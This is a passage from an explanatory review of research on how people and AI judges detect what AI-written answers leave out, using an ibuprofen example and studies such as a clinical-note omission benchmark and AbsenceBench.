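This probably wouldn't carry over to omissions. The warning told people to look for inaccurate information, and the ibuprofen reply contains none. A notice that answers may be incomplete would point to the right problem but wouldn't tell readers what to look for. The researchers note that motivation can't improve detection unless people also have the ability or knowledge to act on it.

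The AI judge that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes shows how such a notice could go wrong. When its instructions also mentioned missing information, its d′ rose only from 0.04 to 0.23, while its threshold c fell from 1.33 to 0.36, so most of the apparent improvement came from reporting problems more readily.

### Asking what is unknown

A reader can also stop to ask what they don't know. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) argue that people are often overconfident because they neglect missing evidence. In their first study, people answered two-choice trivia questions, wrote down their thoughts and judged how likely their answers were to be right. Those who thought more about what they didn't know were less overconfident.

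That could just mean that careful people do both, so in two further studies the researchers asked people to list unknowns before rating their confidence. This lowered confidence on topics where people had been too sure of themselves, but not on topics where their confidence already matched their accuracy.

The selective drop matters because overconfidence is an average. Someone could eliminate it by subtracting 15 points from every confidence rating, without getting better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The result suggests that people adjusted their confidence more selectively. But it compares whole subjects rather than single answers, and it concerns people's own answers to trivia questions, so it can't show whether listing unknowns would raise d′ for incomplete texts.

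Someone reading about ibuprofen might write, "I don't know whether it matters which blood pressure tablets I take," which is useful because it leads to the right follow-up question. But a reader who has never heard that painkillers can harm the kidneys won't write "kidneys", however long they think about it.

### Listing criteria before reading

Readers can instead decide what a good answer must cover before they see one. Frank Kardes and colleagues reported in 2006 that people were less prone to omission neglect when they considered their criteria before reading about a product. The order matters because a description can change what people consider important, as it did for the students who read about bicycles.

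This research examined how people judged products, not whether they could name what a description lacked. People who judge an incomplete description more cautiously after listing their criteria may just have become more cautious in general. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that listing criteria doesn't make people equally cautious about complete descriptions.

Suppose that a reader tries the method on the ibuprofen question. They take a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor but know nothing about kidneys. Before opening the chatbot, they write down four things a safe answer must cover. They read the reply, find gaps and ask the chatbot to fill them. In this invented example, the chatbot adds: "Keep to a few days at most. Ibuprofen can make blood pressure tablets work less well, so measure your blood pressure daily and stop if it rises. People who have had a stomach ulcer or an allergic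 reaction to aspirin should not take it."

| What the reader listed | Original reply | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is safe with my tablets | Missing | Seems covered: the tablets may work less well |
| How much, and for how long | Dose only | Covered |
| Who should not take it | Missing | Seems covered: people with ulcers or an aspirin allergy |
| When to stop or get help | Only if the pain gets worse or persists | Seems covered: if blood pressure rises |

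The list worked well on the original reply. It exposed the reply's most obvious fault, that it didn't mention blood pressure tablets, and the follow-up then revealed a real risk that the reply had left out.

But the reply still leaves out the kidney risk, even though every line of the list now seems to have an answer. The method failed because the reader could name the topic, "safe with my tablets", but not the specific risk that belonged under it. The list may even have made things worse, because a reader who skimmed the reply might have kept a vague doubt, while this one checked four requirements and concluded that all were met.

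A broader question, such as "What is the most serious thing that could go wrong for someone on my tablets?", might get the chatbot to mention the kidneys even if the reader hasn't thought of them. But this depends on the chatbot, and the reader may accept a rise in blood pressure as the answer. Using a list from someone who knows the subject is safer. For example, the NIDDK advises asking how any over-the-counter medicine may affect the kidneys, and checking the answer against that question would have shown that it left them out.

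A list can also cause false alarms. Someone who writes down "price" will mark a safe answer as incomplete if it doesn't mention the price. The method should therefore raise sensitivity (d′) only to the extent that the list contains what matters, and a pharmacist's list will raise it more than a patient's.

### Answering first

Writing a full answer before seeing the AI's takes more effort, but gives readers something to compare the AI's answer with. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (2026) tested this order at Yale in May 2025. All 104 first-year medical students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a clinical note without an AI scribe. Afterwards, 47 volunteered to look at a scribe's note on the same encounter and revise their own. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading scored ten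 parts of each note.

Nine of the ten parts barely changed, but the average score for the "chief complaint", the short statement of why the patient came, fell from 69 to 60 out of 100. To get full marks, students had to state how long the symptoms had lasted, and only eight of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. The researchers think students probably copied the AI's brevity and so left out the duration. The drop could also be chance, since it was one of ten comparisons and had a p-value of 0.05.

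If the researchers are right, some students replaced a better sentence of their own with an incomplete one. They had met the patient and had their own note in front of them, so they had far more to check against than most readers of a chatbot's answer. In a survey, 26 of the 47 agreed that the AI note "left out important details". Knowing that the note had gaps evidently didn't stop the group from letting one through, though the survey didn't ask which details they meant.

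The researchers suggest that writing first may explain why the rest of the notes held up, but they can't show this because no group saw the AI's note first. They also can't tell sensitivity to omissions from general suspicion, because the study included no complete AI notes that students might have wrongly called incomplete.

### Forced pauses

Readers may not bother to answer a question themselves before seeing the AI's answer unless the software makes them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three designs intended to make people think before accepting an AI's advice with two simpler designs. The first of the three made people decide before seeing the advice, then let them change their minds. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Both simpler designs showed the advice and an explanation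 immediately, and one added a note when the AI was unsure.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. The AI was simulated and gave bad advice on a quarter of the meals.

The simulation's mistakes were close to omissions. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, but on the meals it got wrong, it had missed the one with the most carbohydrate and so recommended replacing something else. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that the rice, say, was missing. The researchers measured which ingredient people chose, not whether they noticed the gap, but this is one of the few experiments in which noticing a gap would have led people to the right choice.

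| When the AI's advice was wrong | Simple designs | Designs that forced thought |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 27% | 26% |

Nearly all of the extra rejections of the AI's advice ended with the right ingredient, which suggests that people had looked at the plate. Suspicion alone would often have led them to another wrong ingredient. They still did much worse than people with no AI, who chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals.

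The forcing designs didn't improve overall performance. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% with the simple designs. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. By a rough calculation from the published averages, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from 72% to 67%. If we count rejecting wrong advice as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people got better at telling wrong advice from right. They also became somewhat more inclined to reject advice in general.

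Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, based on a correlation in which people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. That correlation could arise partly because trusting people follow bad advice whatever the design. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple designs, but average trust (3.72 for forcing designs compared with 3.91 for simple ones, out of 5) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78) did not differ significantly.

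The researchers also split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Both halves got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the half that enjoys thinking more improved significantly on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. That half also liked the forcing designs less than the other half did.

### Critical questions beside the answer

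Software can also show criticisms next to an AI's suggestions. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested AI-written criticisms of up to two sentences, which they call provocations. The 24 participants shortlisted either charities to fund or films to watch, using criteria that the AI proposed. Half of them also saw a provocation with each criterion. One provocation, for instance, was that a detailed funding proposal doesn't guarantee success.

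Some of these criticisms exposed omissions. A participant judging charities on their past performance hadn't considered that new charities have no record to judge. Another added a criterion after a provocation raised factors they had "not previously thought about". The main weakness of the reader's own list is that the reader has to think of the missing item, and these criticisms remove that need. But the participants were recognising gaps that the software had named, which is easier than finding gaps unaided.

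The measured effects were weak. People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists and talked more about the criteria while they worked, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups performed almost the same number of actions in the software (155 with provocations, 152 without). With 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

People who saw provocations were significantly less likely to report that they had considered whether the AI could be wrong, with an average of 3.08 out of 5 compared with 4.08. Drosos and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on the provocations instead of questioning the AI themselves. If so, readers could become less alert to gaps that the provocations don't cover. But this was one of only three significant differences among the 30 questions in the two questionnaires on reflection. Chance alone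 would produce one or two, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

The experiment didn't measure hits or false alarms, so it can't show whether provocations raise sensitivity. Sensitivity would be hard to measure in this task because there was no correct shortlist.

### Checking other sources

Professional fact-checkers who land on an unfamiliar website tend to leave it quickly and check other sources. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who studied them at Stanford, called this lateral reading. Teachers have used it mainly to help students judge whether a website is trustworthy, but it could also help readers notice omissions, because another source may contain a missing item that the reader couldn't have named.

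The closest evidence on AI answers comes from an experiment that tested web search but included no teaching. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each rated nine answers, some accurate and others containing subtle or glaring fabrications. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three fixed search results, and the last ran a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in.

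| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | Answer only | Fixed search results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtly false answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Glaringly false answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

People who searched for themselves rated false answers lower and accurate ones higher. The gap between accurate and subtly false answers more than doubled, from 0.32 to 0.74 points. Suspicion can't explain the higher ratings for accurate answers, so this is the clearest sign of improved sensitivity from any of these remedies. Fixed search results lowered the ratings of false answers by about as much but left the ratings of accurate ones unchanged.

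The searches worked under good conditions, with a sensible query supplied by the researchers and at least one correct answer in about nine in ten searches. A search for "ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets" would probably lead to a page that mentions kidneys, such as the National Kidney Foundation's, but a search for "ibuprofen dose" might only confirm what the chatbot had written. The reader must also look for what the chatbot's answer left out, whereas the people in the experiment only had to see whether the sources contradicted the answer.

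Trials of AI literacy teaching that test people on omissions are hard to find. The closest with a proper measure of detection is the training session for intelligence analysts described earlier, which raised their sensitivity. But the analysts were learning to recognise AI-generated images, which have visible flaws that a teacher can point to, whereas an omission such as a missing kidney warning leaves nothing to see. Training might help more if it taught people which questions to ask in a particular field, although that would help them only in that field.

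### Time, acceptance and persistence

The remedies with the best evidence also tend to require more effort from readers. "Sound" in the table means accurate or correct, because none of the experiments used complete answers as a comparison.

| Remedy | Effect on judgements of sound answers or advice | Extra time | Reaction of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | None detected | Seconds | Not reported |
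| Listing unknowns | Not tested on texts; confidence stayed the same where it was justified | Time to write a short list | Not reported |
| Listing criteria | Not tested on AI answers | Time to write a short list | Not reported |
| Answering first (students' notes) | Not tested | Time to write a whole note | 31 of 47 thought an AI note would help as a first draft |
| Forced thought | Followed slightly less often, by a rough estimate | 30 seconds in the waiting design | Rated more complex |
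| Provocations | Not tested | Two sentences per suggestion | Mostly rated helpful, but some would ignore them |
| Own web search | Rated more accurate | One search per answer | Rated the AI lower |

People may not accept even the remedies that work. Two-thirds of the Yale students thought it would be helpful to see the AI's note before writing their own, although writing first was meant to protect them. People who searched the web rated the AI 3.33 out of 5 overall, while those who saw only its answers rated it 3.55. A company that added such a check could therefore make its product less popular by helping customers see its mistakes.

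False alarms are likely to limit all of these remedies in everyday use. Suppose one answer in ten has an important gap and readers behave like the people who judged the meals. Forcing them to think would raise the share of gaps they catch from 36% to 52%, but they would also doubt about a third of the complete answers. Only 15% of their doubts would be justified, compared with about 13% without it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For omissions, that would require software that can detect when an answer probably has a gap, or a simple rule such as pausing whenever someone asks about combining medicines.

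None of the experiments with AI tested people again weeks later. Warnings may well lose their effect with repetition. One participant compared the provocations they saw to warning text they were used to ignoring, and others expected to skip the provocations when in a hurry. In early research on training people to avoid biases, the benefits often failed to carry over to new problems unless the training was extensive or people knew they were being tested. Later work found that some training does carry over to settings without reminders.

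Drosos and colleagues describe older work by Gavriel Salomon in which a computer periodically asked students questions, such as what image they had formed from a text. The students' reading comprehension improved lastingly. Readers might form a habit of asking what a text leaves out in the same way, but Salomon's students were learning to understand what was in the text.

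## Can an answer be presented so that its gaps show?

Readers who check an answer against their own list can find only the gaps they think of. The answer could list some of its gaps for them. If the ibuprofen reply ended with "This answer does not cover blood pressure tablets or the kidneys", the reader would only have to decide whether that mattered. Labelling a gap puts it on the page, and people learn more easily from what is present than from what is absent.

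But software has to detect a gap before it can label it, and a chatbot that recognised the kidney risk as relevant could simply have described it. Labels make more sense when software can detect that something is missing but can't supply it. The San Diego tool that summarised only two notes because a patient's records were too long could have stated that it had left out the rest. A chatbot could state that it has no information about which tablets the reader takes.

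Researchers have tested four ways of presenting answers that might reveal gaps. The table shows how each would apply to the missing kidney warning.

| Design | Could it reveal the missing warning? | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of what the answer doesn't cover | Yes, by naming the kidneys | The statement leaves them out too |
| Several answers side by side | Yes, if one of them mentions the kidneys | They all have the same gap |
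| The source, or passages from it, beside the answer | Yes, if the text on display mentions the kidneys | The passages cover only what the answer covers |
| Marks on the doubtful or reliable parts of the answer | No, because there is no sentence to mark | Always |

Only the experiment on stated limits used answers with planted omissions, and it measured how complete readers thought the answers were, not whether they noticed the gaps.

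### Stating the limits

Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, had 160 online workers in the United States each rate ten three-sentence answers. Half read good answers and half read flawed ones, which contained factual errors, favoured one point of view or covered only one aspect of a complex topic.

Some participants saw the answers alone. Others also saw a source and the system's confidence, plus a note about limitations if the answer was flawed. For some of these participants, the additions were deliberately wrong. The source didn't support the answer, the confidence score was low for good answers and high for flawed ones, and the note described an irrelevant problem, such as that a source could be out of date when the real problem was that the topic was controversial.

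Participants did not rate the flawed answers as significantly less complete, less factual or less fair than the good ones. This is weak evidence about whether people notice omissions, because only some of the flawed answers were incomplete. In addition, each participant saw only good answers or only flawed ones, so nobody could compare the two.

Participants found answers with accurate additions more useful than answers with wrong additions, but they gave the highest ratings to answers with no additions. This was true of both good and flawed answers. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that the additions either cluttered the answers or made people more critical. If people did become more critical, they seem to have been more critical of good answers too, which would mean they were more suspicious in general, not better at spotting flaws. The researchers always tested the additions together, so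 the effect of the limitation notes alone is unknown.

Participants also failed to tell relevant limitation notes from irrelevant ones. They rated both about equally for helping them realise an answer's limitations, although the researchers had tried to make the irrelevant notes easy to spot. But they gave lower ratings to the reversed confidence scores. Of the 160 participants, 18 commented that the limitation and confidence information had helped them understand what the system and its answers could not do. Some people who had seen the wrong versions also made positive comments.

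The notes seem to have given general warnings about types of problem, such as a controversial topic, without naming what was missing. A reader told "This topic is complex" has nothing specific to look up. A note such as "This answer does not cover the kidneys" identifies the gap and may well work better, but the experiment didn't test notes of that kind.

### Several answers side by side

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a second answer may contain something that the first left out. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) first collected 60 pairs of answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, September 2023 version) and sorted the differences between them. In some pairs, both answers reached the same conclusion, but one gave more supporting details or explained a detail more fully, so comparing them could reveal an omission.

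The main experiment tested a different kind of inconsistency, in which the answers contradicted each other. The researchers asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, then read one, two or three AI-written passages, each naming either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. They then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity.

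Lee and colleagues found that people who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI than people whose passages agreed. Average comprehension was about the same in both groups, but it also depended on how many passages were correct and whether the first one was. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found that conflict significantly improved comprehension. The improvement appeared among people who read two passages but not among those who read three.

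One of the three questions asked for the country, so the comprehension score partly measured whether people had chosen the right country. Conflict also improved scores on a question about a supporting detail that differed between the passages, but not on a question about a detail that all the passages shared.

Lee and colleagues also looked at people whose first answer differed from the AI's. When there was only one passage, or all the passages agreed, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer. When three passages disagreed, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer, including 11 of the 16 who had been right at first and then saw two wrong passages and one correct one. The researchers suggest that many people simply counted how many passages gave each answer, and that a third passage may have given them too much to read carefully.

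A majority vote among answers would be a poor way to find omissions. If two answers about ibuprofen leave out the risk to the kidneys and a third mentions it, the vote would discard the fact that the other two missed. A reader who sees all three answers may not need to notice the gap, because the third supplies the missing fact.

Extra answers help less if they share the same gaps. Suppose, as an invented example, that each answer has a 50% chance of mentioning the kidneys. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one mentions them is 75% with two answers and about 88% with three. But if the model never connects the question with kidneys, ten answers will all omit them. Readers might even find that agreement reassuring, since nearly everyone in the experiment accepted a conclusion when the passages agreed on it.

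Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. That rule may not suit omissions, because it depends only on accuracy. Their suggestion that software highlight the differences between answers is more promising, though they did not test it. Highlighting would draw attention to, for example, a kidney warning that appeared in only one answer.

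### The source beside the answer

Readers can also find a gap by comparing an answer with its source. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 people with technical expertise use Google and one of three AI search tools (YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity). They thought aloud as they asked about their own fields and about debates such as whether zoos should exist. All 21 complained that the AI answers lacked detail, and 19 complained that the answers didn't present a full range of views.

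Access to the sources let one participant notice that an answer followed the slant of the question, although the sources "actually spoke about all the negatives and positives". But the participants were experts whom the researchers had asked to comment on the answers as they read. In the experiment with the fictional AI called Theta, most people never opened a source.

Software can show readers the relevant parts of a source so that they don't have to open it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They gave 162 people in the United States 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation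 by a language model. The instructions described this model as a different AI that would check the answer.

The table shows the results. The last two rows are estimates from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
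| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw the AI explanation caught significantly fewer of the wrong answers. About 70% of the answers were right, and these people accepted far more than that. The table's estimates of sensitivity (d′) were similar in all three groups, from 1.8 to 2.0, but the threshold for rejecting an answer (c) was 0.4 with the full article, 0.1 with the paragraphs and 1.2 with the AI explanation. The explanation therefore seems mainly to have made people reluctant to reject answers. This is hard to see in overall accuracy because most of the answers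 were right.

Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. People might have accepted fewer wrong answers if the model had looked for faults.

The three paragraphs worked well for false answers, but they could easily hide an omission. The software chose paragraphs that shared words with the answer and with the topic of the question. For the ibuprofen reply, the same method would probably choose paragraphs about tablets, food and doses, which would confirm what the reply states but also leave out the kidneys. Searching the source for words from the reader's question, such as "blood pressure", would be more likely to find the missing warning.

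Some evidence suggests that excerpts cause people to miss things. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with a full text but missed more key information. In their own experiment, the form of support made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers, such as locations. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with the AI explanation. They also did somewhat better than those with the three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

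A full source is often long, and few people would read the complete ibuprofen label before taking a tablet. The software could also use the reader's question to show where in the label to start.

### Marking what is reliable

Some systems estimate which parts of an answer are likely to be true and highlight them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared highlighting with removing the doubtful parts. They recruited 148 people from their own company, IBM, to read AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Human checkers had already labelled each fact as right or wrong, so the labels were far more accurate than a real system's estimates would be.

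Each participant saw one of five versions. The first was the original text. The second highlighted the doubtful parts, and the third highlighted the reliable ones. The fourth replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", and the fifth made them vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

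| Version | Correct judgements | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Perceived completeness (1 to 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 3.22 | 3.45 | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 3.39 | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 3.61 | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed, with a marker | 86% | 3.87 | 3.07 | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 3.43 | 56% |

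Readers of the versions with doubtful parts removed or made vague trusted the AI more than readers of any of the other three versions. They also judged significantly more statements correctly than readers who saw the doubtful parts highlighted. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding doubtful content can be better than highlighting it.

Neither kind of highlighting can expose an omission. Highlighting the reliable parts of the ibuprofen reply would mark every sentence, which might make it look even more complete.

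The "[..]" marker shows where something is missing but not what. The version with the marker had the lowest average rating for completeness, but the differences between versions were not significant. With only 27 to 33 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. Do and Geyer suggest another reason, which is that participants knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies and so couldn't tell whether anything important was missing. About as many people opened Wikipedia with the markers (59%) as with the original (58%). A marker may have to name what is missing to prompt a search.

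Making text vague is a form of over-smoothing. Participants rated the vague biographies almost exactly as complete as the originals, although the vague versions contained less detail. Losing those details did little harm here because they were false. A real system would sometimes remove a true detail that it mistook for a doubtful one, and readers would have no sign that anything was missing. Do and Geyer acknowledge that their methods could hide valuable information and advise keeping vagueness to a minimum in medicine.

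### Would readers take a list of gaps as complete?

The main objection to stating gaps is that readers may assume the list is complete. Suppose the ibuprofen reply ended with "This answer does not cover pregnancy, asthma or use in children." A 60-year-old man without asthma might conclude that nothing else was missing and be less likely to ask about his kidneys than if he had seen no list.

Adding "and other topics" to a list of gaps may not be enough to make readers consider the gaps it doesn't name. This is an inference, mainly from the fault-tree experiments, and not a finding about AI answers. In those experiments, people neglected the car problems missing from a list even though it had a branch for "all other problems". The experiment by Łajewska and colleagues offers some indirect support, since participants didn't seem to notice when a limitation note described the wrong problem.

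Even if the objection is right, an incomplete list could do more good than harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 25% of readers notice an important gap when there is no list, 90% notice it when a list includes it, and 10% notice it when a list leaves it out. A list that included the important gap 60% of the time would raise the share who notice it from 25% to 58%. With these figures, a list would help on average if it included the important gap more than about 19% of the time. But readers would be worse off than with no list whenever the important gap was left out, and a list that only ever mentioned trivial gaps would lower the share who notice the important one to 10%.

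A fixed form might reduce the problem. Pharmacists could choose the same headings for every answer about a medicine, such as dose, other medicines, kidneys, stomach and pregnancy, with "not covered" under any heading the answer didn't address. The reader would see "not covered" under "kidneys" even if the chatbot hadn't recognised that kidneys were relevant. The form would still miss any risk without a heading, and it would work better for questions about medicines than for questions nobody had anticipated.

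Researchers could test the objection by giving people the ibuprofen reply with no list of gaps, a list that names the kidneys, or a list that names only other gaps. If people given the last list asked about kidneys less often than people given no list, the list would have falsely reassured them.

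## Can a second AI model find what an answer leaves out?

A second AI model could look for gaps in every answer, which few readers have time to do. How well this works depends largely on what the second model can compare the answer with.

### Deleted lines and added lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest case, in which the model can see the full original. It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. It scored answers with F1, a percentage that is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few that aren't missing. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 71.2% and 69.6%. A simple program that compares the texts line by line would score 100%.

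Three models also did the reverse task, in which the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter characters instead of deleting anything.

| Task (F1 score) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find lines deleted from poems | 73.5% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Find lines inserted into poems | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Find lines deleted from code | 35.7% | 31.3% | 29.0% |
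| Find lines inserted into code | 97.1% | 92.1% | 86.2% |

The average difference is 57 percentage points, but part of it probably comes from the choice of insertions. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem or a piece of code, so a model could find it without comparing the two versions. Lines from a similar poem would have made a fairer test.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is "attention", the mechanism by which these models weigh the parts of a text against each other, because a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker at each gap, average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama. This fits their explanation, but a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. Markers aren't a practical remedy, because anyone who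 could place them would already know where the gaps were.

Newer models may do much better on this test, but Fu and colleagues point out that even a model that solved it might not handle omissions well in general, because the test covers only deleted lines and always supplies the original. A model checking a summary has to notice a missing fact even though the summary words everything differently from its source.

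### Clinical notes with a known gap

Fox and colleagues tested that harder task in August 2026, using their fact lists from transcripts of medical consultations. Their benchmark contains 500 pairs of clinical notes. In 298 pairs, one note lacks a fact that the other contains, and in the remaining 202, one note has a commission error.

To remove a fact, the researchers had a model find every place where the note stated it. They then deleted either all of these statements or only the main one, and had a panel of AI models check the result. Forty-four percent of the complete removals failed this check, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Notes often state a finding both in the patient's history and in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. The researchers discarded the failures, so the remaining complete removals probably overrepresent facts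 that a note states only once.

They then tested eight versions of an AI judge, a model that reads the transcript and a note and looks for problems. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and whether it ran once or eight times. For each version, they calculated how often the flawed note in a pair got a worse rating than the sound one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

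When judging single notes, the version that scored best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Rewording the instructions helped in one case. The researchers' employer already used a judge whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the share of incomplete notes that the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%, but the judge still missed about three-quarters of the incomplete notes.

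These results come from one family of GPT models. When Fox and colleagues gave two of the eight sets of instructions to a Gemini model, it also did far better on commission errors (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But with one of those sets, it flagged about 20% of incomplete notes with a false alarm rate between 0.9% and 3.6%, which none of the GPT judges matched. The improvement may come from reasoning rather than the model, because Gemini could reason before answering and the researchers had turned this off for the GPT judges.

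### Listing the facts, then checking each one

The method that helped most replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. Fox and colleagues built it as a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A second stage removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, then grades the rest by how much it would matter if the note left them out.
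3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and looks again for any that seem absent.
4. The software flags the note if a fact graded "critical" is absent.

A question in the third step might be whether the note records the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. A model can answer this by searching the note for that specific fact.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. It detected 39.7% of the omissions graded critical, and each flag included the missing fact.

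The researchers also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. It produced a single prompt that has the model list the transcript's facts and then check each one, much as the pipeline does. This worked badly at first, flagging 23.0% of incomplete notes and 21.9% of complete ones. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones. The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returned only a score and didn't name what was missing.

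Sensitivity (d′), calculated with the formulas given earlier, is about 1.2 for both methods, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. d′ is about 0.1 for the best of the eight ordinary judges.

Further experiments on 151 of the pairs suggest why the pipeline works. An ordinary judge, which gave one overall score, reached 0.57 on omissions. This rose to 0.63 when the judge was given the pipeline's list of facts, to 0.67 when it could reason at length without the list, and to 0.70 with both. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.79. The list helps, but a model seems to lose much of the benefit when it gives only one overall score.

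Averaging the verdicts for each note loses information too. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with omissions contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes a note's score. On the same 151 pairs, flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of incomplete notes, while flagging notes that scored below a cut-off with the same false-alarm rate caught 7.6%.

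Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, a company that sells AI evaluation tools, and his team designed the pipeline. Fox was also the physician who reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed. He wasn't told which conclusion came from which, and he sided with the pipeline every time. The team has published its prompts and test notes, so others can check the results.

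A more serious objection is that the pipeline may do well partly because it resembles the process used to build the benchmark, which also listed facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a deliberately crude version with different prompts scored 0.80 on the same pairs. That makes it less likely that the result depends on shared wording, but the crude version also lists facts from the transcript. Independent clinicians have yet to confirm that they would count the removed facts as omissions, and the researchers call this the main unresolved question.

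In 57 notes, the researchers had removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Fox and colleagues count the misses as failures because the remaining statement is usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look. But the fact is still in the note, so it isn't an omission under the definition used here. Excluding these notes, the pipeline caught about 31% of omissions and the single prompt about 44%.

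The pipeline is also poor at spotting false statements, because a note can contain every listed fact and still include an invented one. It scored 0.66 on these commission errors, lower than all eight ordinary judges, so anyone using it would need a separate check for them.

### What happened on real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran the methods on 261 notes that commercial AI scribes had written. An earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The table includes d′, calculated from the published rates.

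| Method | Notes | Incomplete notes flagged | Other notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | Benchmark | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Pipeline | Benchmark | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Single prompt | Benchmark | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| Best ordinary judge | Real | 29.9% | 9.8% | 0.8 |
| Pipeline | Real | 51.7% | 22.4% | 0.8 |
| Single prompt | Real | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.2 |
| Single prompt, stricter cut-off | Real | 32.2% | 5.2% | 1.2 |

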